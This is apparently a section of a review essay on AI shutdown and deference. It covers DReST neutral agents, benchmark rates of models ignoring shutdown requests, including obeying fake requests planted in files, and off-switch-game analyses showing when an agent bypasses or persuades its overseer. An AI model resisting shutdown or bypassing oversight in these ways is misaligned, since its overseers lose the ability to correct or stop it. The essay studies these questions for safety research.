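Thorstad objects that DReST teaches agents to give up valuable work. He describes a gridworld in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button to extend it to five. Ordinary agents often learn to press the button and collect both of the coins on the board. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, so on average it collects less. Adding coins that the agent can reach only in a long run makes the loss as large as we like, and the agent's USEFULNESS score does not reflect it. Thorstad thinks that longer lives are often better because the agent can go on doing good in them. He accepts that some safety measures are worth a loss of performance, but doubts that anyone has shown this one to be necessary.

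Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that USEFULNESS differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. They chose it because an agent that always took the longer life to collect more coins would violate POST, and a more advanced agent that did the same might resist shutdown.

Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, because they can make long-term investments. He compares a neutral agent to a person who is certain they cannot change their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance were small, the person would still make long-term plans.

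This answers the worry that neutral agents will be short-sighted, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad. Suppose his gridworld is slightly unpredictable, as the real world is, so that the button works 99% of the time and a run has a 1% chance of lasting five steps even if the agent doesn't press it. Suppose also that the agent gives up a coin worth 1 if it presses the button, and that a long run lets it collect another 10.

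| | Short run | Long run | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 (probability 0.99) | 11 (probability 0.01) | 1.1 |
| Press the button | 0 (probability 0.01) | 10 (probability 0.99) | 9.9 |

A neutral agent now never presses the button, so it does even worse than if it pressed it half the time. For the same reason, an agent that had nearly finished a long job wouldn't spend even a minute asking for an extension, unless its developers had trained it to value asking.

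The loss is smaller if people decide how long the agent runs. An operator who wants the other coins can press the button, and the agent won't give up anything to stop them. The loss would be largest for agents that must work for long periods with no one available to extend their time. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet measured this loss, but they plan to compare how well neutral agents pursue goals when the score no longer depends on the length the agents chose.

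### Shutdown resistance in current models

The high rates of paying in these experiments do not measure disobedience, because nobody in the prompts asks the model to shut down. The model learns from the prompt how its work will be scored, and then gets the option to raise its expected score by running for longer. Measured rates of disobedience to actual shutdown requests are much lower.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) reports 63,000 tests on seven models, with tasks from two programming benchmarks and recorded conversations with software developers. The models could check whether a shutdown request came from their trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the source of the tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on one of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

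Non-compliance was usually higher when models had no way to verify requests. On the same benchmark, it rose to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B, and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. Some models also obeyed fake requests planted in the files they were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests. Part of the problem is therefore identifying who sent a request, which DReST does not address. But some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine.

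Schlatter and colleagues had found much higher rates of resistance to shutdown in a few models. But Thorstad notes that they tested thirteen models and that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, which resisted only 2% of the time when instructed to put shutdown above everything else.

These figures support Thorstad's view that a clear request makes a large difference to current models. They are less reassuring about agents that might act before anyone makes a request. *ShutdownMod* would count an agent as fully compliant if it persuaded its operator never to send a request. It also tests only models pursuing goals given in the prompt, and a model that had acquired harmful goals in training might resist more.

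Cullen and colleagues use prompts to test whether a model will act in advance to make shutdown less likely, but the model only has to name its choice. They plan to try DReST on agents that carry out tasks on computers, where staying on would take real time and effort.

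## Whether an uncertain agent still defers to people

A neutral agent lets people switch it off because it won't give anything up to stop them, whether or not it cares what they want. Another approach gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch working. The agent tries to give people what they want but isn't sure what that is, and it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence of what they want. Unlike the arguments for danger, this argument for safety assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. If real agents have imprecise credences or incomplete preferences, they might be less willing to defer than the argument predicts.

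### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Taking the action at once represents every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but only the person knows $U$, the action's utility to them. Switching off has a utility of 0.

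In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. A robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60.

| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | | 0 |
| Book at once | midpoint of −40 and 60 | 10 |
| Ask Alice and obey her | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 | 18 |

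Alice approves the booking if its utility to her is positive. Rob gives this a probability of 0.6, with an average utility of 30 in those cases. He gives a probability of 0.4 to the booking being bad for her, with an average utility of −20. Asking her first prevents the booking in those cases, so it is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 more than booking at once.

If the person never makes a mistake, waiting always yields the greater of $U$ and 0, so

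$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[U],0).$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This holds even for a confident robot, but the advantage can be small. If Rob thinks Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5.

The result depends on a link between what the person does and what is good for them. If the robot thought that people pressed the switch at random, it would learn nothing about what is good for them from being switched off, and waiting would never be better than the best alternative.

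The robot also has to be uncertain. If it already knows $U$, asking a person gains it nothing, and leaves it worse off if the person might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that keeps learning about a person will usually become more certain of what they want, so its reason to defer may weaken as it becomes more capable.

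### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent can choose an act $f$ now, or first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence $E$ is true. Good proved that

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f E_{p(\cdot\mid E)}[U(f)]\ \ge\ \max_f E_p[U(f)].$$

The left side is the expected utility of learning and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. Learning can't make the agent worse off in expectation, because whatever it learns, it can still choose the option it would have chosen without learning.

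The theorem assumes that the information is free and leaves the agent's options unchanged. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by conditionalisation, the standard rule that sets its new credence in a claim equal to its old credence in that claim given the evidence.

Neth argues that AI agents may not meet these conditions. Some theories of choice drop independence so that agents can give extra weight to bad outcomes, and such agents sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them. Agents with imprecise credences sometimes refuse it too. Even an expected utility maximiser may doubt that it will update correctly, because exact conditionalisation can take too much computation and any physical system can malfunction. Neth points out that any such doubt, however small, makes refusing information the best choice in some situation. This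 rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often an agent would refuse.

### News that widens a credal set

Imprecise credences cause trouble here through an effect called dilation, in which an agent's range of probabilities widens whatever it learns.

In this example, the new drug has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 of passing its trial, and someone has tossed a fair coin out of the agent's sight. A friend who knows both results tells the agent only whether they match. A match is either heads and a pass or tails and a failure.

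If the drug's probability of passing is $x$, then heads and a pass have a joint probability of $x/2$, and tails and a failure have one of $(1-x)/2$. The probability of a match is therefore 1/2, and

$$\Pr(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=x,\qquad \Pr(\text{heads}\mid\text{no match})=1-x.$$

Before the news, every member of the agent's committee gives heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, the members disagree about heads as much as they do about the drug.

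Now offer the agent a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails.

| When the agent chooses | Probability of heads | Expected value of the bet | A maximin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.5 | 0.5 | Takes it |
| After hearing "match" | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Refuses it |
| After hearing "no match" | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Refuses it |

A maximin agent that hears the news first will refuse the bet and get nothing. If it can foresee this, it will pay up to 0.5 to bet without hearing the news. An agent that uses maximality may also get nothing, because maximality allows it either to take the bet or to refuse it after the news. If the agent knew nothing about the drug, its range for heads would widen to between 0 and 1.

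The philosopher Roger White argues that dilation reveals a flaw in imprecise credences, since news about an unknown event seems irrelevant to a fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the news is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in the event is exactly 1/2. If several people had different precise credences about the drug, each would respond sensibly to the news, and they would then disagree about the coin. This defends the beliefs well, but the agent still loses the 0.5.

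The agent would lose nothing if it kept to a plan made before the news, "take the bet whatever the friend says", because that plan has an expected value of 0.5 under every function in the set. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* measures the value of information by comparing plans made in advance. Since a plan can always ignore the news, being able to hear it can't make the best plan worse. So the aversion to information arises because the agent has a credal set and also chooses afresh after each piece of news.

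### An error-free person

The friend's news has this effect because it bears on the coin only through the drug, whose probability is unknown. By contrast, an answer from a person who never errs reveals whether the proposed action is good. An agent that defers to this person gets $U$ if $U$ is positive and 0 if it isn't. Deferring is therefore at least as good as both acting and doing nothing for every value of $U$, and so under every probability function.

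For example, suppose one member of Rob's committee thinks Alice's utility lies between −40 and 60, and the other thinks it lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 10 to the first member and 40 to the second. Asking is worth 18 to the first and 40.5 to the second. The range of values for booking overlaps the range for asking, but both members favour asking, so maximality, E-admissibility and maximin all require Rob to ask.

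Neth notes that information aversion matters only if the person's decision doesn't take effect automatically, because otherwise the agent never has to choose using its widened credences. But even when the agent must still decide what to do after hearing the answer, an error-free answer leaves it no doubt about whether to go ahead, so imprecision alone gives it no reason to avoid asking.

Imprecise credences can even make perfect information more valuable. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* gives an abstract example, which can be pictured as a robot that has to cut either a red or a blue wire and knows nothing about which is right. Cutting the right wire is worth 1 and cutting the wrong one is worth −1. Under maximin, cutting either wire without knowing which is right scores −1 and a perfect answer scores 1, so the answer is worth 2 to the robot. It would be worth at most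 1 to an expected utility maximiser. The difference disappears if the robot can choose a wire by tossing a coin, since that guarantees an expected utility of 0.

### When people make mistakes

Real people misread proposals, mishear questions and sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves. Neth shows how little of this it takes to remove a confident agent's reason to defer. Suppose Rob thinks Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90, and that there is a probability $\epsilon$ that her answer is the opposite of what she wants. Asking and obeying is then worth

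$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45+0.1\,\epsilon\times(-5)=40.5-41\epsilon.$$

Booking at once is still worth 40, so Rob books without asking if Alice's error rate $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%. He tolerates more error when he is less confident. In the original example, with a range from −40 to 60, the same calculation puts the value of asking at $18-26\epsilon$, and Rob asks unless $\epsilon$ is above about 31%.

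This case is consistent with Good's theorem, because obeying someone differs from learning what they think. At an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and obeying her is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says.

Rob may be right to do this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on its own estimate of their preferences can serve them better than an obedient one. But that depends on how good the estimate is. Neth points out that the game was meant to avoid having to write down the right goals, and choosing the right prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth adapts another of Russell's examples, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn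 the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and expects them to make enough mistakes when answering, it goes ahead without asking.

Imprecise credences could help or hurt here. The next few calculations are only an illustration, and the numbers in them are invented. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10, with a probability $q$ that it is worth 10, and the person gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Acting is worth $20q-10$. Deferring is worth

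$$0.8q\times 10-0.2(1-q)\times 10=10q-2.$$

Let the agent's credal set give $q$ every value from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Option | $q=0.6$ | $q=0.8$ | $q=0.9$ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Defer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to act or to defer. A maximin agent defers. An expected utility maximiser defers if its credence is below 0.8 and acts if its credence is above 0.8. So an agent with imprecise credences could be safer or less safe than a precise one, depending on its decision rule and the precise agent's credence.

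Suppose next that the agent can overrule the person after hearing a refusal. The refusal lowers the agent's range for $q$ from 0.6–0.9 to about 0.27–0.69, so the expected utility of acting ranges from −4.5 to 3.8. A maximin agent obeys the refusal. An agent using maximality may obey or overrule it, but obeys if it also keeps to the status quo and counts doing nothing as the status quo.

Maximin favours deference in these cases because the agent is unsure about its own proposal, but it can favour acting when the agent is unsure how reliable the person is. When the person's error rate is $e$, deferring is worth $10(q-e)$. If $q$ is exactly 0.75 and $e$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, deferring is worth between 3.5 and 7.5 and acting is worth 5. The maximin agent therefore acts without asking, because the person might be unreliable enough to make deferring worth only 3.5.

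Dilation returns if the agent can't tell whether an answer is evidence for or against its proposal. Let $q$ be exactly 0.9 and let the error rate be anything from 0 to 1. After either a "yes" or a "no", the probability that the action is good could be anything from 0 to 1. A maximin agent that chooses afresh after the answer would do nothing and get 0. Acting without asking is worth 8, so the agent would rather not ask. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) analyses a similar problem, in which someone knows how likely an event is but not how a signal relates to it. If the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible, ignoring the signal does much better than updating on it and guarding against the worst case.

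In this case, an agent does avoid oversight because its credences are imprecise, but only if it takes seriously the unusual possibility that the person's answers are worse than guesses. If it were sure that the person is wrong less than half the time, a "yes" would always raise its probabilities and a "no" would always lower them. An agent might doubt the answers this much if it couldn't tell whether its operator or an attacker was answering, so reliable ways to verify who is speaking would help here too.

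### When the agent and the person know different things

People can also be perfectly rational but poorly informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. In one example, an AI assistant has code meant to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

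| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve the code on version 2.0 and reject it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. A fully rational assistant that acts in the user's interests therefore bypasses the user half the time. The payoff rises partly because the user can now infer from a request for approval that the assistant has the newer code.

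Imprecise credences wouldn't restore deference in this example. Suppose the assistant has the older code, gives version 1.0 a probability $v$, and expects the user to approve only on version 2.0. Running the code is worth $4v-1$ and asking first is worth $v-1$, so running it is better than asking for every $v$ above 0. If the assistant's range for $v$ extended below 0.25, maximin would make it leave the code alone, which is worth 0, rather than ask.

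Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. If instead the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to defer. Giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example with three versions, the assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, because the better-informed user can make a finer distinction when the assistant does ask.

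Letting the AI send messages can have the same effect. In one constructed example, an AI that always waits for the person hardly ever waits once it is allowed a single extra message. If the AI can tell the person everything it has seen, though, always deferring is optimal again. These results describe what is best when the AI and the person share the same goals, so less deference here goes with better outcomes. But if the AI's goals turn out to be wrong, the person will have fewer chances to stop it.

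### People who cannot rank the options

An agent can also mistake a preferential gap for unreliability. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a learning stage to the off-switch game. The person first sends the robot a set of choices between options, the robot uses them to estimate the person's utility function, and only then does it decide whether to act, defer or do nothing. With one utility function and no cost for communicating, there are four cases:

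| | Robot certain of the utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on the numbers |

In a longer paper, Benavoli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom sent 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only a single best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while robots with various approximations to Bayesian uncertainty sometimes did. This is good evidence for building systems that track their uncertainty about what people want, even imperfectly.

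They then consider people whom designers force to rank options they can't compare. If such a person has two utility functions and weights them differently each time, their rankings can reverse, and a robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversals as errors. These apparent errors are largest where the two functions conflict most.

The ice cream example shows how this weakens deference. Suppose a robot could swap the eater's pistachio for mint with chocolate chips. As before, the eater's two utility functions give pistachio 3 and 1, and mint with chips 2 and 3. From many forced choices, a robot might learn the average of the two functions, on which the swap is an improvement of 0.5. But if the weight the eater puts on each function varies evenly from 0 to 1, they will refuse the swap one time in three. A robot that is certain the average is correct expects to gain 0.5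 by swapping without asking, but only 2/3 × 0.5, or about 0.33, by asking first, so it doesn't ask. It treats the eater's refusals as mistakes, although they come from a gap in the eater's preferences that the forced choices gave them no way to express.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say they can't compare two options and having the robot learn several utility functions. They prove that if the person makes no errors, no alternative is better than deferring under all the functions. They also expect the robot to defer more often, because several functions are harder to estimate than one.

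Under this result, the robot may defer but doesn't have to. Suppose, as Benavoli and colleagues do, that the eater keeps their pistachio unless a swap is better under both functions. Asking then leaves the utilities at 3 and 1, whereas swapping without asking changes them to 2 and 3. Neither outcome is better under both functions, so a robot that has learned both can't rank them, and maximality lets it choose either. Benavoli and colleagues assume that such a robot takes no action, which amounts to Bewley's inertia. Without that rule, a robot could understand the gaps in people's preferences perfectly and still choose for them.

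They also reply to Neth that a robot can have precise credences about which incomplete preferences a person has, so modelling those preferences doesn't require the robot to have imprecise credences. This is correct, and it gives designers a way to avoid dilation, but it doesn't help with a robot that ends up with imprecise credences anyway. In response to the problem of mistaken answers, they say that their model already includes human error, but their own fourth case shows that including it doesn't restore the guarantee.

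### Giving shutdown priority over everything else

In some proposals, deference doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an AI chooses between acting and asking, and its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned. *The Veto Variable* notes that Thornley's POST-agents don't need uncertainty about their objective either.

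Benavoli and colleagues propose a rule that puts obedience first. They want a robot that doesn't block a shutdown that a person has ordered, doesn't cause a shutdown when the person wants it to keep running, and ranks its tasks the same way whether or not it is about to shut down. The last condition means that the robot's utility must be a sum of two parts, one for shutting down or running and one for the task. If the first part never changes, the robot will always favour running or always favour shutting down, whatever the person says. The first part therefore has to depend on the person's instruction, for example as a bonus for obeying.

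They doubt that a robot would reliably learn this from examples of people's preferences. If the examples didn't record the instruction, the robot would learn to prefer running or shutting down according to which people had preferred more often. Building in a fixed bonus for obeying avoids this problem, but a large enough gain from disobeying can outweigh the bonus. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth up to 10. The robot will obey if only one task is at stake, but it will disobey if that lets it finish eleven tasks worth 10 each, because it gains 110 and loses 100. Making the bonus infinite would stop this, but every obedient option would then have infinite utility, and the robot would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

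The proposed solution is lexical priority, named after the way a dictionary orders words. The robot gives each option one score for obeying the instruction and another for the task. It chooses the option with the highest obedience score and uses the task score only to break ties.

| Instruction | Robot keeps running | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | (1, task score) | (0, task score) |
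| Shut down | (0, task score) | (1, task score) |

No number of completed tasks can then outweigh an instruction to shut down. The robot can still rank any two options, including two obedient ones, so its preferences are complete. It violates the continuity axiom instead, because no improvement in its work, however large, would compensate for the slightest extra chance of disobeying. As Bales argued, no true money pump exists against agents that violate continuity, so the coherence argument gives little reason to expect capable agents to abandon this priority.

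Absolute priorities are difficult to apply because few outcomes are certain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as an airline does by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

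But a robot may also be uncertain whether it will obey. If it always put its probability of obeying first, it would give up any amount of other work to raise that probability from 99.99% to 99.999%, perhaps by endlessly testing the receiver that picks up its instructions. Developers could have it treat tiny differences in that probability as ties, but over a long series of choices those differences could add up to a large loss of obedience.

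Lexical priority also protects an instruction only after someone has given it. Suppose a robot scores (1, 10) if the person tells it to keep running and (1, 0) if the person tells it to shut down, assuming it obeys in both cases. The first scores are equal, so the robot prefers to be told to keep running. It would give up a task score of 1 to talk the person out of a shutdown, since (1, 9) is still better than (1, 0). A neutral agent would give up nothing to change the instruction. But lexical priority makes an agent obey even when resisting shutdown would help with its task, which neutrality does not do. Benavoli and colleagues point out that lexical priorities can be combined mathematically with incomplete preferences, but they leave open how to build such priorities into a working system.
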